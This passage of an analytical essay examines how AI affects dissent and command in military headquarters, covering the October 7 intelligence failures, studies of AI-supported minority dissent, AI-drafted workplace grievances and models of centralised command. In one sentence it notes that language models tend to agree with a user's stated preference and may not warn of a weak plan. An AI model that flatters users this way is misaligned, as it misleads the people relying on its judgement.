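Numa has given the Post's account its most substantial public support. He said he was "very shocked" to discover that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The software could transcribe a call, but an expert would also know what the speakers meant. Numa was speaking at a museum event and had not published his findings. His complaint is also about removing people who might have understood Hamas, not about ignoring those who did and spoke up.

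Other findings point to ordinary failures to pass on information. Ynetnews reports that in July 2022 the head of the army's Operations Division ordered preparations based on Jericho Wall, but no action followed. Shlomi Binder headed the division in October 2023, and Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody had ever briefed him on the plan.

The newest details come from *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026), which describes at least five signs that reached military intelligence and the Southern Command the night before the attack. They included dozens of newly activated SIM cards, unusual movements by rocket units and the arrival of Hamas's military chief in an underground shelter. Officials considered each sign separately and found a reason to play it down. The technology for collecting intelligence had evidently not failed completely, since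 the signs arrived.

Better software might even have helped. Israel National News reports a later finding that the conclusion might have been different if someone had put all the warnings on a single map, which data-merging systems such as Maven do well. But the outlet also reports that the Gaza Division had a "warning model" that left out a large Hamas raid. The model may have been only a checklist, but even an advanced tool could have the same omission if the people who built it thought such a raid impossible.

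### How much of this applies to a planning staff?

Unit 8200 collects and interprets intelligence. It does not compare courses of action or write a commander's orders. An analyst with an unwelcome report is like a logistics captain who doubts there is enough fuel for a plan, in that both need a busy superior to listen. But the captain is objecting to a plan the superior may already favour, while the Unit 8200 analyst was trying to warn of a threat her superiors did not think was real.

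The unit's AI also differed from a language model. Before October 2023 it was mostly machine learning that sorted intercepts, searched images and scored people as possible militants. These systems could not draft a persuasive case for a plan or answer an objection in fluent prose. The episode therefore provides little evidence on whether a junior officer keeps quiet because a language model's output supports the other side. It is more relevant to a headquarters that moves posts, promotions and attention from people who know the enemy to people who know the software.

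Everyone who has explained the disaster had reasons to favor a particular explanation. Some of the Post's sources may have lost influence under Sariel, but they are anonymous, so this cannot be checked. The army's analysts and Unit 8200 have blamed each other. Yehoshua's *October 7 was not an accident* reports that Sariel accepted responsibility in a speech to about 600 commanders in early 2025, but called the failure "a disease that spread through the military". In the quoted remarks, he blames army-wide assumptions about Hamas and does not mention AI. An independent account has been slow to arrive. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) says an interim order delayed his audits by about 15 months, and in November 2025 the government was still refusing to set up a state commission.

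Hindsight also makes the right warnings easier to recognise. Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards during several earlier exercises, and no attack had followed. There are no published figures on how many other alarms from junior analysts proved false, or on how often Unit 8200's commanders agreed to hear such warnings before and after Sariel took over. The unit's emails and calendars may contain much of that information. The case against AI would be much stronger if commanders turned away far more analysts after 2021, especially those whose reports did not come from the new systems.

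## Can language models help junior officers challenge senior judgment?

The officer in Unit 8200 who warned about Hamas's drills already had a clear and well-supported case, so a language model could have done little for her. But other junior officers suspect something is wrong and lack the time or skill to make a case before the commander decides.

The hopeful argument is about them. Suppose the operations officer presents a plan at ten in the evening, the commander will decide at six, and a logistics captain doubts the fuel. With a model, the captain can take three steps overnight, and a fourth has to follow in the morning:

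1. The captain checks the plan's figures and finds that operations forgot the tankers' return trip.
2. The captain drafts a rival course of action that starts later.
3. The model helps turn "this won't work" into a one-page paper in the format the staff respects.
4. The senior officers take the paper seriously.

Each step has some evidence behind it, but the evidence for the fourth is mostly discouraging.

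### One number or a whole plan?

The captain has the strongest case when checking a figure. A fuel calculation has a right answer, and anyone can confirm by hand that it leaves out the return trip. The model may also make mistakes, as it did with travel times in the Fort Polk drafts, but the captain can catch those the same way. Nobody seems to have measured how often junior officers make such checks.

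Producing a rival course of action is harder, because it involves matters such as artillery and air defence that a logistics captain may know little about. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at IG Group, a derivatives trading company. AI made it easier for them to attempt work outside their usual roles, but did not make novices as good as the people whose job it was. With a model's help, a captain who has planned attacks before might therefore produce a decent alternative, but one who hasn't might produce a plan that only looks decent.

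Even when senior officers have the same language models, the models can help a junior officer more if the time saved lets that officer finish a rival plan before the briefing. Suppose a plan takes 20 hours of work and the briefing is eight hours away. An operations section with five planners can finish in about four hours, but a captain working alone cannot finish in time. If a model cuts the work by 60%, the captain needs eight hours and just makes it. The operations section saves time as well, but its plan would have reached the commander anyway.

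The captain has little time to spare, though. If five of the 20 hours are spent on phone calls about roads and tankers, which a model can't shorten, the captain needs 11 hours (5 + 40% of 15). The captain then either misses the briefing or skips the calls and presents a plan nobody has checked. The operations officer can also ask a model for a rebuttal, which the captain has to answer after a night without sleep. A captain short of time would do better to challenge one number in the senior's plan than to write another plan.

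### Three seniors, one junior and a chatbot

Soohwan Lee and four colleagues at UNIST, a South Korean university, tested whether AI helps once the discussion starts. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes how they put 96 people into 24 groups of four and randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. The seniors would later decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, or so everyone believed. (The researchers paid them all the same.)

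Each group held two 20-minute discussions in an online chat, one about promoting a team leader and one about choosing a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, so the junior started each discussion outnumbered three to one.

Each group held two discussions, one with AI and one without. In 12 groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it a private message, which it would reword and post as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature, and the seniors couldn't tell whether a person was behind the AI's messages. The researchers expected juniors to feel safest with this hidden channel.

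| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus hidden channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The hidden channel had the opposite of the expected effect. Juniors who had it felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied than juniors without any AI, and all three differences were statistically significant. Juniors with the channel rated their own influence at 2.42 out of 7. The seniors' ratings hardly changed.

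The interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The junior lost nothing when the ignored point was the model's own, but when it was secretly the junior's, the junior had to watch the seniors ignore it and could not easily defend it without giving the secret away. A junior might also have to wait eight messages for the model to post. Some juniors disliked the model's rewording too, and one complained that it had made an idea sound too formal.

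The plain counterarguments worked better. Juniors who had them were more satisfied and felt somewhat less marginalised than juniors without AI, though they felt no safer. One participant said that because the AI also disagreed, they no longer felt like "the only one who stood out from the group".

Lee and colleagues also report that the hidden channel increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more, averaging 709 characters against 578 without AI, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

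The AI also did little to change the decisions. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that support for participation may not be enough to change outcomes. This is weaker evidence against the hopeful argument than it seems, because neither task had a right answer and the juniors were told to prefer the bold option without being given better evidence for it. The experiment therefore tested whether AI can help a minority preference prevail. A captain who has just telephoned the depot brings a fact, which ought to be harder to ignore than a preference.

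The study was also small, with only 12 juniors for each version of the AI, and the seniors held their power for less than two hours. In a headquarters, a colonel's opinion can affect a captain's career for years, which could make a hidden channel more attractive. The researchers accept that such a channel might still be worth having where open dissent is severely punished. But it would give a logistics captain little anonymity, because everyone would guess who had raised the issue of fuel.

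### The robot that ignored the senior doctor

Making a senior talk less may be easier than changing the senior's mind. In *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy*, Komura, Ozaki and Yamada (2024) used a child-shaped robot, 28 centimetres tall, to try to get seniors to talk less. They formed ten groups from a Japanese university and its hospital, each with one experienced doctor and two students or less experienced doctors. Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine, on topics such as how to explain it to a reluctant patient.

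The robot sat on the table and behaved differently each time, in random order:

- It stayed still.
- It turned towards whoever was speaking, and every minute it turned to the person who had spoken least and asked, "What do you think?"
- It did the same for the two juniors but ignored the senior doctor.

The robot's behaviour affected how long the senior doctors spoke (p = 0.026). The effect looks large (partial eta squared = 0.333). The robot's behaviour accounted for a third of the variation in speaking time that remained after the researchers allowed for differences between groups. The effect on the juniors' speaking time narrowly missed statistical significance (partial eta squared = 0.273, p = 0.057).

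The title still overstates the findings. In pairwise comparisons, the seniors did not speak for significantly less time with the robot that ignored them than with the one that treated everyone alike (p = 0.053) or the one that stayed still (p = 0.089). The number of turns people took did not change significantly either. Komura and colleagues admit they cannot conclude that the robot suppressed the seniors' dominance, and they call for more refined experiments. With ten groups, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. The seniors were about equally satisfied in all three discussions, which is mildly encouraging.

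Puzzlingly, when the robot stayed still, juniors were more satisfied in the groups where speaking time was less equal. Perhaps they found it stressful to talk in front of a senior doctor, and the researchers suspect that the robot's prompts eased that stress in the other discussions. Speaking time is also a poor measure of dissent, since a captain could talk for twice as long without mentioning the fuel. A chief of staff can also ask the captain for an opinion, and has more authority than the robot.

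### Answering for the model

A captain who uses AI to challenge a senior officer may also have to defend the AI. Kate Kellogg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues studied how well junior professionals do this. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes their July and August 2023 interviews with 78 consultants who had one or two years' experience and had just used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing company. The interviewers asked the consultants whether AI might cause problems with their managers and how they would deal with those problems.

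The juniors expected managers to worry about whether the output was accurate, relevant and explainable. Their remedies differed from those of experts on generative AI:

| Concern | What juniors suggested | What experts suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets things wrong | Use it to improve human drafts, not to write from scratch | Choose tasks where some errors are acceptable |
| Nobody can tell whether an answer is right | Train users to check the answers | Use models that link to their sources |

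According to MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024), the juniors also wanted managers to review their prompts and teams to agree on when to use AI. The researchers recommend changes to the system and across the firm, such as displays that show how uncertain an answer is and a way to report incidents. They wrote that the juniors' tactics "ran counter to" those of the experts, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff*.

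That verdict seems a little harsh. The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* cautions that the juniors were not necessarily wrong. At Fort Polk, people kept the errors out of the orders by checking the output, and no captain can redesign GenAI.mil. The study compared the juniors' advice with expert opinion but did not measure whose advice prevents more mistakes. Its subjects were also new to a technology that hardly anyone understood in 2023, while today's captains have had years to learn it.

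But the gap that Kellogg found could still damage a junior officer's credibility. Suppose the captain's paper predicts that the convoy will arrive four hours late, and the operations officer asks how the captain knows that the model is right. The captain replies that the answer looked sensible and the arithmetic was correct. An AI specialist then points out that the tool's road data are a month old, which everyone who runs the system knows. The captain had checked the answer but not the system that produced it. Warwick Business School's *No short cuts to success* describes the same mistake in consultants who overlooked company-wide risks. The staff will remember that the captain trusted a bad tool, even though the prediction may still be correct.

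A senior officer who makes the same mistake probably loses less credibility, because colleagues have other reasons to trust that officer's judgement. The captain can reduce the risk by basing the objection on the depot's figures and the telephone call, and using the model only to do the sums.

### More grievances, and longer ones

Civilian workers already use AI to write formal grievances to their employers and claims to employment tribunals, the British courts for workplace disputes. This is the best evidence that AI helps people with little power put their objections into official form.

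The number of extra challenges AI has caused is harder to estimate. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals received about 14,000 claims from individuals in April to June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. Claims brought by groups fell by 19%. This is roughly what we would expect if AI mainly helped people without support from a lawyer or union, but the number of group claims fluctuates from quarter to quarter, and the statistics do not record who used AI.

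The headline of Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* goes further than the judges did. Minutes of a March 2026 meeting, quoted in Irish Legal News' *Britain*, record the judges' shared view that AI was "likely behind" an increase in the complexity of claims. The president of the tribunals in England and Wales called this view anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). In *Employment Tribunals Under Strain* (2026), the law firm Herrington Carmichael expects claims to keep growing because of new employment law and because workers know more about their rights.

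Irish Legal News reports that applications for interim relief, an order that can make an employer take a worker back or keep paying wages, have risen more than a hundredfold. General discontent is unlikely to explain such a jump in an obscure procedure, but chatbots could have contributed by mentioning it to people who had never heard of it.

Surveys of employers are consistent with this, but they mostly measure suspicion. Irwin Mitchell's *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* reports that 60% of 200 human resources professionals suspected AI in at least one grievance. Colletta (2026), in *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise*, reports that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders have seen an increase in AI-assisted complaints or legal claims. The one-in-three figure in Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes*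 applies only to employers who had already seen more disputes about bullying, harassment or discrimination. Irwin Mitchell is a law firm and the last survey comes from the insurance broker Gallagher, and both benefit when employers worry about disputes.

Employers' responses to AI-drafted grievances are a fair guide to how a chief of staff might react to a junior officer's AI-drafted challenge. In the Irwin Mitchell poll, 52% found such grievances harder to resolve, often because of their formal or legalistic language. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* cites a Financial Times report of a thousand-page grievance that came with a user guide. An employment lawyer interviewed in Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026) lists great length, many headings and American spelling among the signs of AI drafting. He advises employers to investigate these complaints as they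 would any other, and to meet the employee early to find out which concerns are real and which the AI added. Since June 2026, tribunals have been able to limit how much written material they will consider in applications for interim relief.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* sets out the argument that AI partly offsets the imbalance between employers and workers who cannot afford a lawyer. That argument applies only partly to a headquarters. A tribunal is an outside judge that has to answer a claim even if it is irritating to read, and many claimants have already left the job. A captain who objects to a plan while it can still be changed is often objecting to the person who will write the captain's evaluation. The claim figures also don't show whether workers who use AI win more often. In a headquarters, the closest equivalent to a grievance is a written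 nonconcurrence. AI would probably lead to more and longer nonconcurrences, and a chief of staff who gets several long ones in a night will soon ask for them to be kept to one page.

### Would a colonel read it?

A senior may dismiss an objection because it looks machine-written. The seniors in the Korean experiment dismissed objections when they saw the AI label, and several participants said they might have paid more attention if the messages had seemed to come from a person. An objection made in person has no such label, but the style of a written paper can reveal that a chatbot helped. A colonel who recognises a chatbot's headings may assume that the captain hasn't thought about the problem. TechCentral.ie's *AI generated complaints in the workplace present new challenges* quotes a warning to employers not to dismiss a concern because they dislike its tone, which suggests that some are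 tempted to.

The captain can avoid most of this by using the model to prepare and then speaking without it: "The tankers need two trips and the plan allows for one. I called the depot an hour ago." Nobody can dismiss that as machine-written. This approach makes little use of the third step in the hopeful argument, but that step probably matters least for experienced staff officers, who write in the approved format every day. It should matter more to a newly arrived lieutenant, or to an officer working in a second language in a NATO headquarters.

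Help with wording does not remove the career risk of objecting. A captain who stays silent out of fear already has an objection, and wording it better does not make it safer to deliver. Presenting a finished rival plan could even increase the risk. An operations officer can easily accept a question about the return trip, but a captain who brings a rival plan is in effect claiming to do the operations officer's job better. In experiments by Tost and colleagues, powerful people ignored experts more often when they expected to compete with them. If the rival plan is weak, the model may not warn the captain, since models tend to agree with a user's stated preference.

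A language model can help the captain object earlier. If checking the fuel by hand takes until dawn, the captain has to raise the problem in front of everyone, after the operations officer has presented the plan and perhaps after the commander has praised it. If the check takes ten minutes with a model, the captain can go to the operations officer's desk at half past ten and mention the return trip quietly. The operations officer can then fix the plan before the commander commits to it, and nobody is embarrassed. The captain may get no credit, and a researcher who counted objections at the morning briefing would miss this one.

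## Does AI move decisions up to commanders or down to subordinates?

A brigade logistics captain who finds an error in the fuel plan can fix it quietly with the operations officer as long as nobody more senior has seen the figures. If the division commander can open the brigade's draft, division headquarters may call about the error before the captain fixes it. The plan improves either way, but when headquarters calls first, the correction comes from the division instead of the brigade.

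Mission command is meant to leave decisions to subordinates. Writers who agree that AI gives everyone more information predict opposite effects on mission command, but they have not measured them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that the growing supply of data is pushing armed forces towards decentralised command. Air University's *Mission Command*, a digest of research papers by American officers, reports Captain Stephanie Albanese's fear that senior commanders will rely less on subordinates' initiative if they have the same live information as units in the field.

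### One model at every echelon

Theo Lipsky, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that AI could centralise command without any general asking for it. He describes a model as "something like one mind". When a lieutenant, a battalion staff and a division staff all rely on it for analysis, each keeps the right to decide, but the army has fewer independent judgements. Army doctrine values mission command partly because it draws on "subordinate ingenuity", which is hard to get from officers who all have "the exact same coach".

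Suppose four battalions must each judge whether the enemy will defend a line of hills. An AI model gets such questions wrong 10% of the time, and captains working alone get them wrong 20% of the time. Battalions that follow the model make half as many mistakes, but if it gives them all the same answer, all four are wrong together 10% of the time. If the captains' mistakes were unrelated, all four would be wrong together only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). The true gap is smaller, because real captains attended the same schools and four battalions would give the model different local facts. Shared mistakes are still dangerous, because a division can usually rescue one battalion more easily than four.

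AI could centralise command in a way that the manuals armies already give every officer do not, because it can provide current information, such as where the enemy is tonight. Lipsky worries that officers will treat AI as more than human, and that a lieutenant will trust it over what a sergeant can see. Lipsky's doubts about whether models can handle new problems look less convincing now, but better models strengthen the main argument, because officers have more reason to defer to them.

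Lipsky would confine AI mostly to frequent, simple tasks such as forecasting fuel needs. Officers would first learn to plan without it, and would have to prove throughout their careers that they still could. Exercises would include models that produce made-up information, much as George Marshall gave students at the Infantry School bad maps between the world wars. The limit on tasks looks hard to enforce now that the Pentagon has offered its whole workforce models that will draft a plan on request.

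Jensen and Kwon (2025) are more hopeful in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drone, satellite and terrain data to choose which ground to hold. Algorithms suggest where to fight, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions before giving orders. Eventually, soldiers would state their intent to machines much as they now do to subordinates. For this, soldiers and machines would need common reference points, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to collect decisions and historical cases as data.

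In their story, nobody above the company commander intervenes, so it does not address Lipsky's point. If Army schools supply the reference points, a platoon leader's machine may also interpret an order as the schools would, which helps coordination but leaves less room for new ideas.

### Should the division know more than the battalion?

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that mission command depends on unequal information, with detailed reports going up and short statements of intent coming down. In their view, more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, so AI would organise the reports and give each commander only what they need. A battalion commander might get one message saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending another within four hours, instead of 40 updates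 about collapsed bridges.

The message saves time, but it already contains most of a decision. The battalion commander cannot tell which reports it is based on, or whether they included a warning that the new route floods. In Matei and Reed's scheme, the software selects information according to the questions a commander has marked as critical. If those are the division's questions, the software may filter out a problem that matters only to the battalion.

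Matei and Reed concede that the same technology can tempt senior leaders to micromanage tactical decisions. They want armies to adjust the flow of information carefully and propose measuring how much data arrives, how long the system takes to process it, how quickly a decision follows and how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations. In one West Point simulation they cite, AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. None of these measures would show whether subordinates were still making their own decisions.

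### Generals who watch the video

Senior officers micromanaged before they had AI. In 2009 the writer P. W. Singer described "tactical generals" who used drone video to direct small actions. One four-star general watched footage of a compound for two hours, then ordered a strike on it and chose the size of the bomb.

In a 2025 thesis summarised by Air University, Major Salvatore Corrado explains how senior officers' access to data can damage a command. When a tactical commander does something slightly unexpected, senior officers watching the data feel compelled to step in. Repeated interventions weaken trust, and subordinates get out of the habit of deciding.

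Technology makes it possible for commanders to centralize decisions, but they also have their own reasons for doing so. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, writes that many US Army commanders distrust subordinates, dislike uncertainty and avoid risk. Lythgoe also shares Mattis's complaint that headquarters demand too much information, and blames technology for it. Answering a division's questions takes time that a battalion staff could spend on its own plan.

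Lythgoe nevertheless opposes pushing every decision as far down as possible. In the 1956 Suez war, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. Israel then gave division and corps commanders more control, and did far better in 1967. Command was not the only difference, since Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's on the first morning of the 1967 war. That campaign also shows that one army can use both loose and tight control. One division commander, Israel Tal, improvised as he advanced along the coast, while another, Ariel Sharon, won a tightly controlled set-piece attack.

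Moving a decision up can be the right choice. Its disadvantages depend partly on what subordinates do once they expect a superior to decide.

### When the boss knows more, the subordinate looks less

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out this cost mathematically. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate possible projects, as a commander and a subordinate might both look for a river crossing. The commander has probability E of finding out which options are good, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed commander picks the option the commander prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate has real authority, because the commander approves whatever the subordinate proposes rather than risk a worse option by choosing blindly.

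The subordinate gets a benefit b when the subordinate's own preferred option wins. Finding out takes effort, which costs ce²/2, so each further gain in the chance of knowing costs more than the last. (Aghion and Tirole allow other cost curves, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The effort pays off only if the commander is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. The subordinate therefore chooses e to make this as large as possible:

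(1 − E)eb − ce²/2

The best choice is:

e = (1 − E)b / c

Take b = 0.8, and suppose a live picture of the battlefield raises the commander's chance of being informed from 20% to 70%.

| Situation | E | c | e | Chance that at least one of them knows | Chance that the subordinate's proposal decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 71% | 51% |
| Only the commander has AI | 0.7 | 1 | 0.24 | 77% | 7% |
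| Both have AI, which halves the subordinate's cost | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 84% | 14% |

The commander's chance of knowing rises by 50 percentage points, but the chance that anyone knows rises by only 6, because the subordinate has mostly stopped looking. An engineer who expects the division to choose the crossing from a satellite image has little reason to drive to the river and survey it. Without a survey, the engineer has little evidence to support an objection if the image is misleading.

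Giving the subordinate AI as well can improve what a force knows and still move its decisions up to the commander. It doubles the subordinate's effort and produces the best-informed pair in the table, but the subordinate's proposal determines the decision only 14% of the time, compared with 51% before anyone had AI. However good the subordinate's tool becomes, that figure cannot exceed 30% as long as the commander is informed 70% of the time and always uses the right to overrule when informed.

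The result is much worse if the video only makes the commander feel informed. Suppose the commander is actually informed 20% of the time, as before, but the subordinate expects to be overruled 70% of the time. The subordinate's effort still falls to 0.24, and the chance that at least one of them is informed drops from 71% to 39%.

In the full model, the commander also chooses how much effort to put into gathering information, and puts in more when the subordinate does less, so the effect reinforces itself. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when the boss has a reputation for leaving small matters alone. A general with too many reports to read leaves the units that sent them more room for initiative, and an AI model that reads the reports for the general takes away some of that room.

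Officers differ somewhat from the subordinates in this model. An engineer will usually check a river bank because soldiers could drown, whether or not the engineer's preferred crossing is chosen. Effort should therefore fall less than in the table, though an officer who has time for only two of three tasks may well drop the one that the division seems to have covered.

### The ambassador and the nurse

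Evidence from factories suggests that information technology does not always move decisions upwards. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; final version in *Management Science*, 2014) opens with the examples of ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors could once decide matters of war and peace because consulting the home government was so difficult, but easier communication made them more like spokespeople. Nurses, however, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they can look up the information they need.

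The researchers therefore expected tools that give people knowledge to push decisions down, and tools that make it easy to consult a superior to push them up. They tested this on American and European manufacturers:

- Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that joins a company's records on orders, stocks, staff and finance.
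- They had less say in firms with internal data networks, and the two associations were about equally strong.
- Production workers had more control over their work where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Networks seemed to reduce that control, but this result could easily have been chance.

The results became stronger when the researchers accounted for the possibility that firms that trust their managers buy different software. They did this by using differences in adoption linked to factors that had little to do with trust, such as a firm's distance from the German town where the leading seller of planning software is based.

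These findings count against the simplest reading of Aghion and Tirole, in which anything that informs superiors weakens their subordinates. They also fit poorly with Golden Triangle, where a shared accounting database moved power from the divisions to head office, though an average across many firms can include such cases. Corporate accountants controlled that database, which may explain why it served more to help head office monitor the divisions than to help the divisions make their own decisions.

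Forecasting software seems to resemble the Golden Triangle database. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, by Labro, Lang and Omartian, used census data from 2010 and 2015 to study more than 25,000 American plants. Plants tended to have less authority delegated to them when headquarters decided what data to gather. All of this evidence predates language models.

### Which kind of tool is a language model?

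A language model can move decisions in either direction. A lieutenant can ask one how to get trucks across a stream and then decide without consulting a superior, much as a nurse can with reference software. A general can have it condense 400 reports to see in more detail what subordinate units are doing, and can send detailed instructions back just as easily.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect very powerful AI to favour the general. It turns local know-how into records that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters deal with far more information at once. Their model covers a head office with N local units, of which it can follow K at a time. Central control produces more value whenever:

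λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a unit's effort, and α is the share of that effort's value that the unit could achieve without head office. For a brigade with four battalions and an α of 0.3, the bracketed term is 1.5. If the brigade can follow only one battalion at a time, central control is better under the formula only when coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. If AI lets the brigade follow all four, that threshold falls to 1.5 times. The model is about who owns a firm's assets, so it applies to command only by analogy.

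Their most vivid example is Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s its headquarters installed software that scheduled when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Mission command is almost the reverse, because commanders set the goal and leave subordinates to plan much of how to reach it.

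Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list exceptions. People on the spot keep an advantage when events are rare, when a decision depends on what someone there can see or sense, when communication is slow or unreliable, and when conditions change quickly. These exceptions cover much of war, especially against an enemy who jams radios, but less of the planning a headquarters does beforehand.

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply by Goldfarb, argues the opposite, that headquarters also have know-how and AI can pass it down to subordinates. With AI, a café owner could forecast demand as well as a chain's head office does. By the same reasoning, a battalion could gain planning skills that once required a division staff, provided it has the tool and the tool works without a link to the division.

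Direct evidence on language models is limited, but it suggests that people with access to them gain influence. Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees at a European technology firm. Those who used a model customised with the firm's own knowledge became more central to its collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. The experiment measured who dealt with whom, so it does not show whether these employees also gained more say in decisions.

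Giving subordinates access to AI may not move decisions down to them if they cannot check its answers. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that the effect of generative AI depends on which layer of an organisation uses it, and that only people with expertise can tell its errors from correct output. If the only engineer who can check a lieutenant's AI-written crossing plan is at brigade, the plan has to go up to brigade, and the decision may well stay there.

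### Two ways to install the same software

A division that wants its battalions to keep making decisions has to give them the AI tool, the data and someone who can judge the output. A general chatbot is a weak substitute if only the division can search the system that holds the current road reports. Lehmann (2026), in *HR-Analytics*, similarly advises that civilian managers who use personnel data should share the results with employees quickly and fully, so that employees learn more about local conditions, and should use the tools to support decisions without fully automating them.

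The division must also settle what its commander sees and may overrule. It could show the positions of companies but not their live video, or let battalions finish a draft before anyone above can open it. Hiding information has a price, since the division may miss a danger that it could have warned about. A promise not to interfere can work better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the commander gives up the right to overrule on some matter and helps only when the subordinate has no answer, effort becomes:

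e = (1 − βE)b / c

The new term, β, is the share of the benefit that the subordinate still gets from the commander's favourite option. With β at 0.5 and the commander still informed 70% of the time, the subordinate's effort is 0.52, and the chance that at least one of them is informed is 86%. That is slightly better than giving the subordinate AI and keeping the right to overrule, but the commander must sometimes accept a plan they know is second best. The gain also shrinks as the two officers' aims converge, because the subordinate can then safely leave the search to the commander. The promise not to overrule is therefore most useful where a battalion and its division tend to disagree, such as over how much fuel to keep in reserve.

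A commander can control subordinates' decisions through the AI tool's standing instructions without ever intervening. If the division's planners write those instructions, the model may rank every battalion's options by speed because the division wants speed. A battalion commander could choose freely from that ranking and still do roughly what the division would have ordered. Letting battalions read and change the instructions would restore some of their choice, though their plans would be less well coordinated. Otherwise, the division might see its battalions acting quickly and within its intent without orders, and conclude that mission command was working well.

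## What happens to dissent when AI makes headquarters smaller and flatter?

A commander with a large staff has many people who might notice that a plan is wrong. Reformers want smaller staffs, and several now propose using AI to achieve this. A smaller staff has fewer people who might object, but those who remain may work closer to the commander and speak more freely. The overall effect on dissent depends on who leaves and how heavily the remaining staff rely on the same model.

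### Why headquarters grew, and why reformers want to shrink them

Headquarters grew partly because aircraft, satellites and computer networks each brought in specialists, and each new section needed people to deal with the others. Hooker (2026), in *The State of the US Army*, reports that the Army staff, the service's top headquarters, grew by 60% after the September 2001 attacks. One American soldier in six is now a commissioned officer, compared with one in 11 in the Second World War. Hooker, a retired colonel who wants more people in combat units, thinks AI offers a clear opportunity to trim this overhead. But he notes that staffs grew despite information technology that was supposed to reduce the need for soldiers, which is a reason to doubt that AI alone will shrink them.

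Reformers complain most about how hard large staffs are to coordinate. A staff of 30 has 435 pairs of people who might need to talk (30 × 29 / 2), while a staff of eight has 28. No staff uses every pair, but larger staffs still need more meetings. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. American University's article on command structures cites the Russian command posts that Ukraine destroyed and a satellite image of an American brigade in training, in which radio emissions make the command posts stand out.

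The other complaint is that large staffs are slow. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), quotes an account of divisions whose main command post works faster than the supply and protection staff at other posts can support. That already makes dissent harder, because a logistics officer who has fallen behind can object only after the main post has finished the plan.

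### Three staffs built around AI agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three replacements for the traditional staff, each based on the work of a different sociologist.

| Design | What the AI agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section has its own agent, and the agents pass work to one another | A few specialists in each section check their agent's output |
| Relational | Competing groups of agents each produce a complete plan | The commander, or a few senior officers, choose between the plans |
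| Adaptive | Planning and operations agents keep revising the plan as reports arrive | A small staff guides the planning agent |

The networked design keeps the most specialists, so an intelligence officer can still reject the intelligence agent's assessment of the enemy. Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade has tried something similar, giving each section its own bots trained on military doctrine, Breaking Defense reports.

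In the relational design, AI agents supply most of the disagreement. One group of agents might plan a defence and another an early attack, while a third looks for faults in both. A commander whose captains are too timid to suggest an alternative would at least see one. But Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that a commander could give the agents a personal set of references, including a treatise on how to fight the unit. The competing plans might then all reflect the commander's preferences.

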